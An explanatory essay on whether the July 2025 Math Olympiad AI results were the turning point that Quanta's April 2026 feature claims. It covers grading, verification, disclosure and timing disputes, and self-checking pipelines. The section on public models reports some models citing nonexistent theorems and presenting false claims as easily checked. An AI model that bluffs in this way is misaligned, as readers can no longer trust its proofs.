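# The 2025 Math Olympiad AI results as the turning point in Quanta's April 2026 account of AI in mathematics

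## Background: the Olympiad, the AI systems and what Quanta claimed

In July 2025, several AI systems solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The journalist Konstantin Kakaes opened his April 2026 Quanta Magazine feature, *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, by claiming that this was the turning point for AI in mathematics.

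### The Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) began in 1959 and takes place every year. Each country may send up to six contestants, none of them yet at university. Under the IMO's *Regulations* (2025), they sit two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems and a limit of four and a half hours. They may bring pens, rulers and compasses, but no books, calculators or computers. The participating countries propose problems, a committee in the host country draws up a shortlist, and a jury of team leaders picks the final six. Proposed problems should be new to competitions and stay within pre-university mathematics, so contestants need ingenuity more than advanced courses. Each proposal must also include a solution, so somebody has already solved every problem on the paper.

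Each problem is scored in whole points from 0 to 7, for a maximum total of 42. Art of Problem Solving's *International Mathematical Olympiad* explains that full credit requires a complete and correct proof, an argument that covers every case, and not just the right answer. Team leaders and the organisers' markers read each script independently against a marking scheme that the jury has approved, then meet to settle the score.

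At most about half the contestants win a medal, and the regulations ask for gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, so about one contestant in twelve wins gold. The jury decides the winners after the marking, so gold depends on a contestant's rank that year, and the score needed varies. Gold required 29 points in 2024. In 2025 it required 35, while silver required 28 and bronze 19, according to *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026).

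The contest has a reputation for finding future researchers. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) reports that 34 mathematicians have won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, since 1990, and that 11 of them had earlier won IMO gold. One of the 11 is Terence Tao, who appears throughout Kakaes's feature.

### Language models and proofs

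A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program trained on enormous amounts of text. *The Shape of Math To Come* (Kontorovich, 2025) describes it as a function that takes the text so far and outputs a probability for every token (such as a word or punctuation mark) that could come next. A chatbot picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again.

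Kontorovich, a number theorist at Rutgers University, uses a small calculation to show why this is an awkward way to do mathematics, where one wrong step can invalidate a proof. Suppose a model gets each step of an argument right 99% of the time, and the argument needs 1,000 steps. If the errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 0.004%. The calculation assumes that nobody catches a mistake after it is written, so a model that checks its own work can partly avoid this problem.

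A reasoning model is a language model that developers train to write out long intermediate working before it answers. They usually train it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, receives a reward for each correct answer, and is adjusted to make whatever led to the reward more likely. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) credits this method, along with extra computing power used when answering, with many of the biggest gains in AI over the preceding year. The report uses "reasoning" to describe what the models observably do and leaves open whether it is reasoning in any deeper sense.

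Proofs can be informal or formal. An informal proof is written in ordinary mathematical English, as a contestant would write it, and a person or another model has to read it to check it. A formal proof, as Harrison (2008) defines it, uses a precise artificial language with a fixed set of steps, so that a mechanical process can verify it. Lean is one such language and is increasingly popular among research mathematicians. Its checking program either accepts a line or reports an error. This guarantees only that the proof is correct for the statement as it was typed into Lean. A person still has to judge whether that statement matches the question the mathematician had in mind.

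### The 2024 precedent

AI had reached medal level a year before the events in Kakaes's opening. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reported that two of the laboratory's systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had together solved four of that year's six problems. Joseph Myers and the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, both former IMO gold medallists, gave all four solutions full marks. The total of 28 points was one short of gold, which 58 of the 609 human contestants won. According to Kontorovich, no AI system could earn even one IMO point in 2023.

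*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes conditions very different from those the contestants faced. AlphaProof works only in Lean, so experts first translated the five problems outside geometry by hand. For those that required finding an answer and then proving it, a Gemini model generated hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof eliminated most of the wrong ones by disproving them. The system then generated variants of each problem, some simpler and some more general, and trained itself on them until it could prove the original. This took two to three days for each of the three problems it solved, whereas contestants get nine hours for all six. One of the three was the hardest in the competition, which only five contestants solved.

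AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds, again after translation. Its solution depended on adding a point that the problem does not mention, a step Olympiad students spend years learning to spot. Neither system solved either of the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported that a Google DeepMind model scored 35 points the following summer without translators. The model worked in English from the official problem statements and kept to the contest's time limit.

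### Kakaes's feature

Quanta Magazine, which covers mathematics and science for general readers, published the feature on 13 April 2026. Kakaes had started reporting it the previous autumn. In *Transformation*, a newsletter the magazine launched later, Kakaes recalls thinking at the time that AI would have a limited effect on research.

The interviewees are mostly research mathematicians. Tao, of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), is the most prominent and among the most enthusiastic. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto expects AI to change a great deal but complains about the rubbish it generates. Akshay Venkatesh of the Institute for Advanced Study, a Fields medallist like Tao, worries about what mathematicians may lose. Kakaes discloses that some of the others have a professional stake in the technology. Pushmeet Kohli is a vice president at Google DeepMind. François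 Charton works at Axiom, a start-up that builds AI for mathematics, and Ken Ono took leave from the University of Virginia to join it. Ernest Ryu of UCLA, whose work is one of the main examples, took leave for a job at OpenAI a few months after sharing that work.

After the Olympiad, Kakaes turns to First Proof, a February 2026 challenge. Mathematicians picked ten research-level questions that were unlikely to be in any model's training data, and entrants had a week to get their AI systems to answer them. The systems solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help. Kakaes then goes back to when using AI for mathematics was a niche pursuit (DeepMind began in 2018, Charton in 2019) before discussing four pieces of research.

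The earliest of these began before the Olympiad. From January to late May 2025, Tao and three colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. In this Google DeepMind system, Gemini writes short programs and an evolutionary procedure keeps improving them. AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known solution to 23 of the problems, equalled it on 36 and fell short on 8.

In October 2025, Ryu used ChatGPT to study a method that Yurii Nesterov proposed in 1983 for finding the lowest point of a mathematical landscape. The method builds up speed as it goes downhill, and for 42 years nobody could prove that it always settles at the bottom instead of overshooting forever. ChatGPT kept producing false proofs that contained useful fragments. Ryu checked each attempt and fed the sound parts back in. After about twelve hours of work over three days, Ryu had a proof for a simplified version of the problem,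 and the full result followed a few days later.

The remaining two belong to more abstract fields. Jordan Ellenberg, Geordie Williamson and three other mathematicians wanted examples that maximize a measure of complexity that arises in studying the ways to shuffle a deck of cards. Adam Wagner of DeepMind ran AlphaEvolve on the question overnight. When the five mathematicians studied the program it produced, they noticed enormous higher-dimensional cubes, which nobody had asked for, inside a structure that specialists had studied for decades. Ravi Vakil of Stanford and two colleagues used tools built on Gemini to get an elegant proof of a simple case. They saw from it how a general argument might go and had the model fill in the details, which left Vakil no longer sure whose idea it was.

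In all four cases people chose the question, and people checked or interpreted what came out.

The last part of the feature covers mathematicians' concerns. Joel David Hamkins of the University of Notre Dame despairs of an "ocean of slop" reaching the journals, and several mathematicians hope that formal proof will help filter it. Hamkins also no longer assigns much homework, because AI writes a substantial fraction of what students hand in. Tao fears that students who can get instant solutions will not build their "mental muscles." Kakaes judged in April 2026 that no single AI result was a world-beating breakthrough, and Tao thought the models "nowhere near the Mount Everests of math." Later that year, however, *Transformation* reported that OpenAI's agents had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems.

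### The argument in five steps

The case for the summer of 2025 takes up only the first two paragraphs of the feature. Spelled out, it runs as follows.

1. In July 2025 "several" AI models solved five of the six Olympiad problems. Kakaes does not name the models or the companies behind them.
2. The result shocked mathematicians, few of whom had expected the programs to become so good so quickly.
3. It did not follow that AI would make important strides in research, because Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers and research deals in open questions.
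4. The result made people pay attention all the same, and mathematicians who had dismissed the models as too error-prone began to play with them.
5. These early adopters found, to their surprise, that the models could help with new mathematics. Soon mathematicians were using AI to discover and prove results, doing in a day what would once have taken weeks or months.

Hence, in Kakaes's words, "The tipping point came in the summer of 2025."

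Kakaes concedes that Olympiad puzzles differ from open research questions, so he links the contest to research through its effect on people. The medal-level score changed some minds, those people tried the models, and the models turned out to be useful. Unlike a direct argument that a machine that can do Olympiad problems can do mathematics, this account requires that some doubters tried the models because of the Olympiad. It would fail if they would have tried them just as soon anyway, for instance because the models on general sale were improving.

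### Three readings of "turning point"

Kakaes's wording leaves room for three different claims about that summer.

One claim, about capability, is that AI became able to do mathematics that it could not do before. Kakaes says this outright further on, calling the summer of 2025 "an inflection point in the capabilities of AI." *Calabi-Yau at 50*, a November 2026 paper on mathematical discovery with AI, makes the same kind of claim with a different date. It reports a general feeling that AI's reasoning ability went through a "phase transition" in the previous eight or nine months, which would mean early 2026. It also says that in July 2025 its author was still telling audiences that AI was about as good as Terence Tao at the age of twelve.

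The turning point could also be when mathematicians changed their minds about what AI was good for. "Made people pay attention" is a claim of this kind, and Ryu, who started paying more attention to language models after the Olympiad results, is an example.

The turning point could also be when mathematicians began to work differently. Quanta writes, "Soon, mathematicians were using AI," and gives the example of Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, one of Tao's partners on the AlphaEvolve project, who estimates that about two-thirds of his working time now involves AI.

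The three dates can differ. A model can have an ability for months before many mathematicians hear of it, and a mathematician who is impressed by an Olympiad score may still keep working without AI.

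## What "gold-medal level" meant in July 2025

Kakaes's "several" AI models roughly correspond to systems from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Harmonic and ByteDance. These systems got their scores under quite different conditions. Of the gold-level scores, the IMO vouched only for Google DeepMind's.

### Who entered, and how

The students sat the Olympiad's two exams on 15 and 16 July 2025, on Australia's Sunshine Coast. OpenAI was the first company to announce a result. On 19 July, its researcher Alexander Wei wrote on X that an experimental model had scored 35 of 42 points.

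Wei and a colleague, Sheryl Hsu, described the attempt in a Scientific American interview, *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025). They and a third researcher, Noam Brown, had decided to aim for the contest only a few months earlier, and Wei calls the effort a "mad dash." Like the students, the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours. It had no internet access or mathematical software. Three former IMO medallists marked its proofs independently and finalized the score once they all agreed. OpenAI then put the proofs online, some of them five to ten pages long. The model offered no solution to Problem 6, which Wei counts as progress because chatbots of the time tended to make something up when they were stuck.

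Google DeepMind followed on Monday 21 July with the same score. The big difference was the marking. Luong and Lockhart reported that IMO coordinators, who mark the students' scripts, graded Google's solutions by the same criteria. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) pointed out that both companies had a gold-level score but only Google had officially entered. OpenAI had tested its model on the problems independently.

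Harmonic and ByteDance used formal proofs. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, discusses both in her Scientific American opinion piece, *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. Harmonic, a start-up, posted Lean proofs of five problems on 28 July. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, first solved four problems with its Seed-Prover system, a silver-level score, and reached five only after more attempts. Riehl adds that people had to rewrite the questions to suit these systems, which needed days to answer them.

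| Company | Announced | Problems solved | Time | Questions | Who checked the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19 July | 5 (35 points) | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Original wording | Three former IMO medallists, for OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind | 21 July | 5 (35 points) | Within the contest's limit | Original wording | IMO coordinators |
| Harmonic | 28 July | 5 | Days | Rewritten for Lean | Lean |
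| ByteDance | By August | 4, later 5 | Days | Rewritten for Lean | Lean |

So "several" holds up. Three companies had five solutions by the end of July, and ByteDance makes a fourth if its later attempts count.

The formal entries are the easiest to trust as proofs because Lean checked them, so their correctness didn't depend on a grader's judgment. But they are the hardest to compare with students' scripts, since students don't get days to work on the paper or questions restated in a more convenient form. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's entries are the relevant ones for that comparison.

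Neither model was for sale. Google DeepMind planned to give a version to trusted testers, including some mathematicians, and later to subscribers of its most expensive plan. Hsu said that the new methods had not gone into GPT-5, OpenAI's next big release. A mathematician who read the news in July and opened a chatbot was therefore using something weaker. Riehl notes that in a parallel test, the best commercial models did not produce a single completely correct solution. This complicates Kakaes's account, in which the medal-level score leads doubters to try the models.

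### Thirty-five points among the students

The International Mathematical Olympiad's *Results* page lists 630 contestants from 110 countries in 2025, with 72 gold medals, 104 silver and 145 bronze. Some accounts give 67 golds, but Joseph Myers (2026), in *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices*, also gets 72 from the IMO's data.

Twenty-six students scored more than 35, and five of them had a perfect 42. Another 46 scored exactly 35, which was both the lowest score that won gold and the most common score in the contest. The most common score had last been high enough for gold in 1994.

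The British team's scores suggest why so many contestants finished with the same total. Three of its six members won gold, and British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025) lists identical marks for all three: seven points on each of the first five problems and zero on the sixth. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's models also scored full marks on those five problems.

Gold medals are supposed to make up about a sixth of all medals, which in 2025 meant 53 or 54. Because of the ties, the jury could not match that number. A cut-off of 35 produced 72 golds, and a cut-off of 36 would have produced 26. The jury chose 35, which came closer to the target. Myers tests several formulas for setting the boundaries, and they all also give 72 golds for 2025.

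At the 2025 International Math Olympiad, 11.4% of the contestants won gold, the largest share since 1981. Coverage of the AI results tended to quote the usual rate, which made the score sound rarer than it was. Luong and Lockhart wrote that about 8% of contestants win gold, and Edwards (2025), in Ars Technica, wrote that fewer than 9% do.

The models also had no points to spare for gold. Their five solutions would have earned silver if the jury had set the gold cutoff at 36, or if a marker had found one small gap in any of them. News coverage in July 2025 would then have been less enthusiastic, even though the models' abilities would have been the same. However, 35 points would have won gold at every Olympiad since 1996, in most years with several points to spare.

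DeepMind's improvement from 2024 to 2025 was real, but its change in rank was less dramatic than its change of medal suggests. Its systems' 28 points in 2024 would have placed them roughly 59th of 609 contestants, and its model's 35 points in 2025 would have placed it joint 27th of 630. The conditions changed far more, since the 2025 model needed neither translators nor days of computing. Even the comparison of ranks is rough, because the exam's content varies too much for an exact comparison with the year before, as a volunteer who helped set and grade the 2025 contest writes in *IMO 2025* (2025).

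### What the IMO put its name to

In a statement for Google DeepMind's announcement, IMO president Gregor Dolinar confirmed that the company "has reached the much-desired milestone," with a score of 35 out of 42. He called the solutions "astonishing in many respects" and said the graders found them clear, precise and mostly easy to follow.

Dolinar, the IMO's president, also said in a statement Riehl quotes that the IMO "cannot validate the methods" behind the AI results. It could not tell how much computing power the companies had used, whether people had been involved, or whether anybody could reproduce the results. In a note at the end of its announcement, Google DeepMind acknowledges that the IMO confirmed the answers were complete and correct but did not review the system, processes or model.

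The IMO, which runs the contest, confirmed only that the five written solutions from Google's model are valid proofs. "Gold-medal level" also suggests that the model worked as a gold medallist does, producing the proofs alone within four and a half hours. The public has only Google's word that the model kept to the time limit and had no human help. For OpenAI's model, it has only the company's word on both of those points and on the marking.

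In *IMO 2025*, the volunteer grader rejects even the phrase "officially graded", calling such claims "misrepresentations at best". The grader distinguishes between consulting a couple of individual coordinators and sending solutions through channels that all the responsible officials have endorsed. Coordinators settle each student's score with the team leader and also compare notes with one another to keep the marks consistent. The grader also reports that at the dinner after the closing ceremony, employees of an AI company, which the post does not name, walked up to graders with laptops and asked them to mark their model's solutions on the spot.

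It is unclear how far this applies to Google DeepMind. The employees with the laptops may have worked elsewhere, and Dolinar's confirmation, which names the company, carries more weight than an informal opinion over dinner. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, repeated on 21 July that IMO coordinators and experts had "officially graded and certified" the results. Neither man described the procedure, so the grader may well be right that it differed from the one used for students.

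It probably made little difference to the score. Most of the hard decisions in Olympiad marking are about how many points to give a promising but unfinished attempt, or how serious a gap is. A complete and correct proof gets seven points under any scheme. Google DeepMind claimed five such proofs and published them, so any mathematician could check them.

The same goes for OpenAI's proofs, although the objection is stronger there. OpenAI decided to take the test, ran it, arranged the marking and announced the result. The volunteer grader wants an arbiter from outside the AI companies to set the conditions and publish them in advance, and OpenAI's attempt met none of these requirements. Its proofs were also harder to read than Google's, and Wei apologised for their peculiar style in the announcement. OpenAI had no points to spare, so one strict coordinator could have lowered its result from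 gold to silver.

Brown replied that OpenAI never had the chance to enter in the form it wanted. About two months before the contest, the IMO had emailed the company about a version of the event for formal proofs in Lean. OpenAI was working on proofs in ordinary language, so it declined, and according to Brown nobody offered an alternative. This explains why OpenAI was not part of the official arrangement in the spring, but not why it didn't ask again in July, when it had a model it thought could win.

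### Tao's imaginary team leader

Just after the contest, Terence Tao raised a broader concern on the social network Mastodon. He argued that it makes little sense to ask whether a task is within AI's reach without saying how much help and how many resources the AI gets. Riehl cites his argument, and the volunteer grader recommends it to readers.

Tao imagines the leader of a national team who bends the rules. The leader might give the students several days for each problem, or put them in a science-fiction machine in which months pass during the exam. The leader might rewrite the questions to make them easier to work with, allow calculators, textbooks and a search engine, or nudge the students towards a good approach. The students might work on a problem together and warn one another about dead ends. All six might attempt every problem, with the leader submitting only the best solution to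 each. If none of the solutions was good, the leader might quietly withdraw the team, and nobody would know it had taken part.

In each version, the students still write the solutions themselves, but Tao thinks a team that might not always reach bronze under normal conditions could reliably reach gold in some of these versions. He therefore refused to comment on any result a company reported about itself without disclosing its methods beforehand, and added that he did not mean any particular company.

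Some of these tricks were used in July 2025. ByteDance's and Harmonic's systems had days to work on rewritten questions. Google DeepMind's model explored several solutions in parallel, and its instructions included some general tips on Olympiad problems. OpenAI ruled out tools and internet access but gave few other details. Riehl objects especially to best-of-n, in which a system writes several solutions and submits the one it judges strongest. She suspects that the students' scores would also have gone up if they had been allowed to do this.

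Nobody can rule out that some companies tried their models on the problems, did badly and didn't report it. The IMO publishes every student's marks, including zeros, but a company had no reason to mention a poor result. The known AI results are the ones that somebody thought worth announcing, so they are weak evidence of how a typical laboratory's best model would have done that month.

Tao's argument undermines any claim that a model beat a given student, or that OpenAI's model was as good as Google's because both scored 35. It does much less to undermine the claim that AI had become able to write proofs for Olympiad problems, because extra time and a choice of drafts help people who are already close to a solution. Most teenagers would still get nowhere on an Olympiad problem with a week, five friends and a calculator. Human help with the mathematics itself would undermine the claim, and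 the IMO said it could not check whether there had been any.

The proofs are therefore better evidence than the medal for Kakaes's claim that AI's abilities had changed. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI was less cautious and called the results a "moon landing moment", a remark Riehl quotes with some scepticism.

### The quarrel over timing

The speed of the announcements caused a separate argument, based partly on public statements and first-hand accounts and partly on secondhand reports.

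Wei's post appeared on 19 July, and nobody disputes that it came after the closing ceremony. The volunteer grader, who was there, writes that an AI company announced its results within an hour of the students receiving their medals. The grader doesn't name the company, but OpenAI was the first to announce. The grader thinks the students deserved the attention for much longer than that, and complains that rival companies then rushed out their own results and that the press wrote about AI instead of the contestants.

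In a statement quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Hassabis said that Google DeepMind had held back its results on the Friday out of respect for the IMO Board. He said the Board had originally asked all AI labs to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had been recognized. Google then got permission to publish on the Monday.

Brown replied that OpenAI had also done what it was asked. Before publishing, the company had spoken to a member of the IMO Board, who asked it to wait until after the award ceremony. OpenAI published soon after the ceremony.

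The claim that OpenAI broke an embargo depends on a later date. Edwards reports that the organisers had asked AI companies to hold their results until 28 July, about a week after the contest. The more detailed accounts, which are second-hand, describe a meeting on 16 July at which the IMO and the companies cooperating with it agreed on the date. Harmonic's publication on 28 July fits these accounts, and so does Google's a week earlier if the IMO released it from the agreement.

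Both sides may be telling the truth. OpenAI was not cooperating with the IMO, so it would not have attended such a meeting, and the one board member it spoke to may have mentioned only the ceremony. Nothing on the record shows that OpenAI knew about the 28 July date and ignored it. But the company could easily have asked what the others had agreed to, and the students would have lost nothing if it had waited a few days.

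Even the grader's complaint about the press supports Kakaes's claim that the Olympiad result "made people pay attention". Part of that attention came from two large companies racing to announce their results on the weekend of the closing ceremony. DeepMind's systems had come within a point of gold the year before, when there was no such race.

### Full marks in 2026

A score of 35 is seven points short of perfect, and AI systems made up the difference a year later. The 2026 Olympiad was held in Shanghai, with the exams again on 15 and 16 July, according to the Australian Maths Trust's *Australia’s brightest young mathematicians compete on the world stage in Shanghai* (2026). On 22 July, two days after the closing ceremony, Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu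 (RedNote in English), had solved all six problems. Huawei announced a perfect score for its own system, Celia, the same day. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got perfect scores, according to an article from the news agency AFP in The Standard.

The arrangements for AI had become stricter, at least as Xiaohongshu describes them. Companies received the problems only after the students had finished and had to submit solutions within a set time, without human intervention. The organisers did the grading. That would meet much of what the volunteer grader had asked for a year earlier. The IMO itself said less about the AI results. The latest items in International Mathematical Olympiad's *News* (2026) include nothing on AI scores between the closing ceremony on 20 July and the Fields Medals on 24 July. Earlier that month, the IMO had announced that OpenAI would give the gold medallists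 ChatGPT Pro subscriptions, so relations had evidently improved.

Tao's point about format still applies. DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026) explains that Xiaohongshu's AI team built a program around a branch of its model to generate proofs recursively and use tools to evaluate and improve them. The perfect score came from that whole system, not from the model the company later released to the public. OpenAI's 2025 model had no tools. The increase from 35 to 42 therefore reflects both better models and more help, and the scores alone cannot show how much came from each.

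Other evidence suggests that the models had improved a great deal without special treatment. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the 2026 problems to four systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, the start-up Axiom Math and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Das reported on LinkedIn that all four had scored 42 and concluded that the frontier had "moved well past IMO math," as quoted in The Standard. Das ran the test privately, without the IMO's coordinators, so the result deserves less trust than an official one. Still, lenient marking alone would be unlikely to produce four perfect scores.

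Cheap models had also improved a lot. Cline, which makes a coding assistant, ran several on the 2026 IMO exam and put the most striking result in the title of its post, *deepseek wins imo gold on 12 cents* (2026). A small version of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 16 points for about 23 cents, matching the median contestant in Shanghai.

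## How the systems produced their proofs

From what the four companies have disclosed, their systems all made several attempts at each problem and then had to determine which were correct.

Checking is also the main obstacle in training. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each success. When a problem has a numerical answer, a program can compare the model's answer with the right one and give out millions of rewards. But somebody has to read a proof in ordinary English line by line. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, Terence Tao said on a podcast in June 2025 that you can't hire enough people to grade such proofs.

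ByteDance and Harmonic had their systems write proofs in Lean, which lets a computer check whether a proof is right. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had their models write in English, so they needed another way to judge the proofs.

### What Google DeepMind and OpenAI have described

Google DeepMind used an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini works longer on hard problems. Deep Think follows several lines of reasoning at once, instead of the single line an ordinary reasoning model follows, and can combine them before it answers.

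Luong and Lockhart add that the company trained this version with new reinforcement learning techniques, which drew on more data about multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving. The company also gave the model "access to a curated corpus of high-quality solutions" to mathematics problems and put some general hints about IMO problems in its instructions. It is unclear whether the model only trained on these solutions or could also look at them during the exam, which would be an advantage over the students, who may not bring books. The announcement thanks 50 named experts for data and evaluations, so a good deal of specialist work went into the model beforehand.

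OpenAI's Alexander Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown described a less specialized effort in an interview with the investment firm Sequoia Capital, *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. Wei had been developing a reinforcement learning technique for tasks whose results are hard to check. Colleagues were sceptical at first, but early progress on such tasks persuaded the team to try for the Olympiad.

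The model also worked for much longer before answering. In his announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, Wei compares tests by how long top humans need per problem: about 0.1 minutes for GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, 10 minutes for the AIME, an American contest, and 100 minutes for the IMO. Longer working times also slow research. Brown points out that if a model needs 1,500 hours for a problem, every test of that model also takes 1,500 hours.

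OpenAI ran a lot of this computation in parallel. Brown confirmed that the system had a "multi-agent component", meaning that several copies of a model worked on the problem together, but declined to describe the exact techniques. He said that they were all general-purpose and that OpenAI was using them, or planned to, in other systems. The Decoder reports that Jerry Tworek, another OpenAI researcher, said the same reinforcement learning system helped train ChatGPT Agent and a model that came second in a programming contest.

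The claim that the method is general matters for Kakaes's argument because a general method should eventually improve the chatbots that mathematicians use, while one that works only on Olympiad problems would do little for their research. So far, the evidence that it is general comes from OpenAI's own staff.

The team could read the model's working as it appeared. Brown could not follow the mathematics, but he noticed that the word "good" appeared often when an attempt was going well, and that question marks became more frequent when it was not. On Problem 6 the working was full of remarks such as "Seems hard", and after much computing the model returned "No answer". Brown thinks a model that reports when it has no answer would be useful in research, since mathematicians had complained to him about convincing proofs that hid a small error. For about a year, a Stanford professor had sent him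 the same problem after each new reasoning model came out. The Olympiad model could not solve it either but, unlike the earlier models, reported that it had no solution.

Neither company disclosed how many attempts its system made at each problem, how much the computing cost, or how training rewarded proofs that no computer could check. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, also asked OpenAI how the model's architecture differed from earlier ones and what data it had trained on, and The Decoder notes that the company did not disclose either. The most serious omission is how the reward worked. If OpenAI really found a general way to train models on work that is hard to check, that was probably the summer's main technical advance, and outsiders could not examine it.

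### Public models on their own

Outsiders could, however, test the models that were already on sale. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested six of them on the 2025 problems. MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, tests models on new contests soon after they take place, before the problems can get into training data.

The researchers used best-of-n, the method that Riehl objects to, with 32 drafts for each answer. In a five-round knockout tournament, the model compared its own proofs two at a time and kept the one it judged better, until one was left. Human judges then graded the winner, two to each proof, against a marking scheme that they had drawn up to resemble the official one. The researchers ran this process four times for each model, and the scores below are averages.

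| Model | Four final-answer contests | IMO 2025, out of 42 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.3% | 16.0 (38%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 13.3 (32%) |
| o3 | 85.3% | 7.0 (17%) |
| o4-mini | 86.3% | 6.0 (14%) |
| Grok-4 | 90.4% | 5.0 (12%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.9% | 2.9 (7%) |

None of them reached the 19 points needed for bronze. GPT-5's 24 answers cost about $200 to generate.

The middle column gives the models' results in four other 2025 contests, which ask only for a final answer. xAI's Grok-4 got nine out of ten of those problems right but earned an eighth of the points at the IMO. The need for a proof clearly explains part of this difference, though Olympiad problems are also harder. Many of Grok-4's drafts gave an answer with no explanation. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could not find a proof, it often cited theorems that do not exist. On Problem 1, o4-mini found the right answer but scored only 2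 points out of 7, because its argument depended on a false claim that it introduced with "One checks easily".

Even these scores depended heavily on the tournament. One judge looked through some of the drafts before selection and estimated that the models would have scored below 10% without it. But best-of-n selection can't produce a correct proof if all 32 drafts contain a mistake.

Reports disagree about whether any public model produced a complete solution, but at least one, GPT-5, did. It averaged 6.8 out of 7 on Problem 5 in MathArena's test, which is possible only if at least one of its four solutions got full marks. In Scientific American, Riehl writes that five models in the test failed to produce even one complete solution. GPT-5 is not among her five because it came out after the contest and MathArena added it later. Mathematicians could not have used it in July.

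The published figures are compatible with Riehl's statement about the five but do not confirm it, because they are averages. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average of 5.0 on Problem 3, for example, could come from four solutions worth 5 points each or from a mixture of full marks and failures.

### Huang and Yang's pipeline

The same public models did much better when a program made them check and correct their own work. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang published such a program, including the full text of its main instructions, in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*. Outsiders can therefore run it, which they could not do with Google DeepMind's or OpenAI's method. The program uses one language model for every step, without web search, code or other tools.

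1. **Draft.** The model writes a first solution. Its instructions put rigour ahead of the final answer, count a right answer with flawed reasoning as a failure, and tell it to present partial results if it cannot finish.
2. **Self-improvement.** The model reviews its draft and tries to improve it.
3. **Verification.** The model now acts as a grader. It goes through the solution step by step and writes a report of every problem it finds, without trying to fix anything.
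4. **Review of the report.** The model goes over the complaints and deletes any that are mistaken. This step is optional.
5. **Correction.** The model revises the solution in response to the report, and the new version goes back to step 3.
6. **Acceptance or rejection.** The program accepts a solution only if it passes the verifier five times. It rejects one that still has serious faults after many rounds.

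The second step compensates for Gemini 2.5 Pro's limit of 32,768 reasoning tokens per request. Huang and Yang found that proving even a trivial fact can take a few thousand tokens, and that the first draft almost always used the full allowance. Many first drafts are therefore poor because the model ran out of tokens. A second request gives the model another 32,768 to work on the existing draft instead of starting over.

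The verifier sorts the problems it finds in a proof into critical errors and justification gaps. A critical error breaks the argument. One example in the instructions is concluding from A > B and C > D that A − C > B − D, which fails for 5 > 4 and 3 > 1 because 5 − 3 is smaller than 4 − 1. After finding a critical error, the verifier skips the steps that depend on it and checks only independent parts of the proof, such as a separate case. A justification gap is a step that may well be true but lacks a sufficient argument. The verifier treats the step as true and continues, so that one report can cover the whole proof.

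Distinguishing gaps from critical errors helps the model correct its proof, since a gap may need only an extra paragraph while a critical error may require a new approach. The model can disagree with a complaint, but its instructions are then to rewrite the passage so that the misunderstanding does not recur.

The five checks at the end are there because the verifier sometimes misses errors. Suppose it misses a certain error one time in five. If its misses were independent, that error would get through all five checks about once in 3,000 times. The misses are unlikely to be fully independent, because the same model made the error and is checking for it, and whatever caused the error may also cause the model to miss it.

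With this pipeline, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems. Huang and Yang compare this with MathArena's best-of-32 scores, which they give as 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1%. In MathArena's paper, however, Grok-4 scored 5.0 points, or 12%. Huang and Yang also give the pipeline's score as about 85.7%, but five out of six is 83.3%.

The improvement is large on any of these figures, but the comparison favors the pipeline. MathArena averaged four attempts at each problem and used human graders. Huang and Yang ran their procedure "some number of times" until it produced a correct solution, and their evidence that the solutions are correct is the full printed proofs, which anyone can check. The proofs don't show how often the pipeline fails, or how much of the gain came from the verifier and how much from using more computing power.

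Huang and Yang also did not measure the verifier's accuracy, although their whole method depends on it. Their impression after long use, which is plausible, is that it seldom misses a critical error and sometimes flags gaps that no mathematician would mind.

In the first version of the work, the instructions also included human hints, suggesting induction for Problem 1 and coordinates for Problem 2. Huang and Yang later removed both hints and still got solutions, but with more computation. This supports their view that the hints mainly saved time. It also shows how a small hint from a person can reduce the computation needed, which was one of the tricks of Tao's imaginary team leader.

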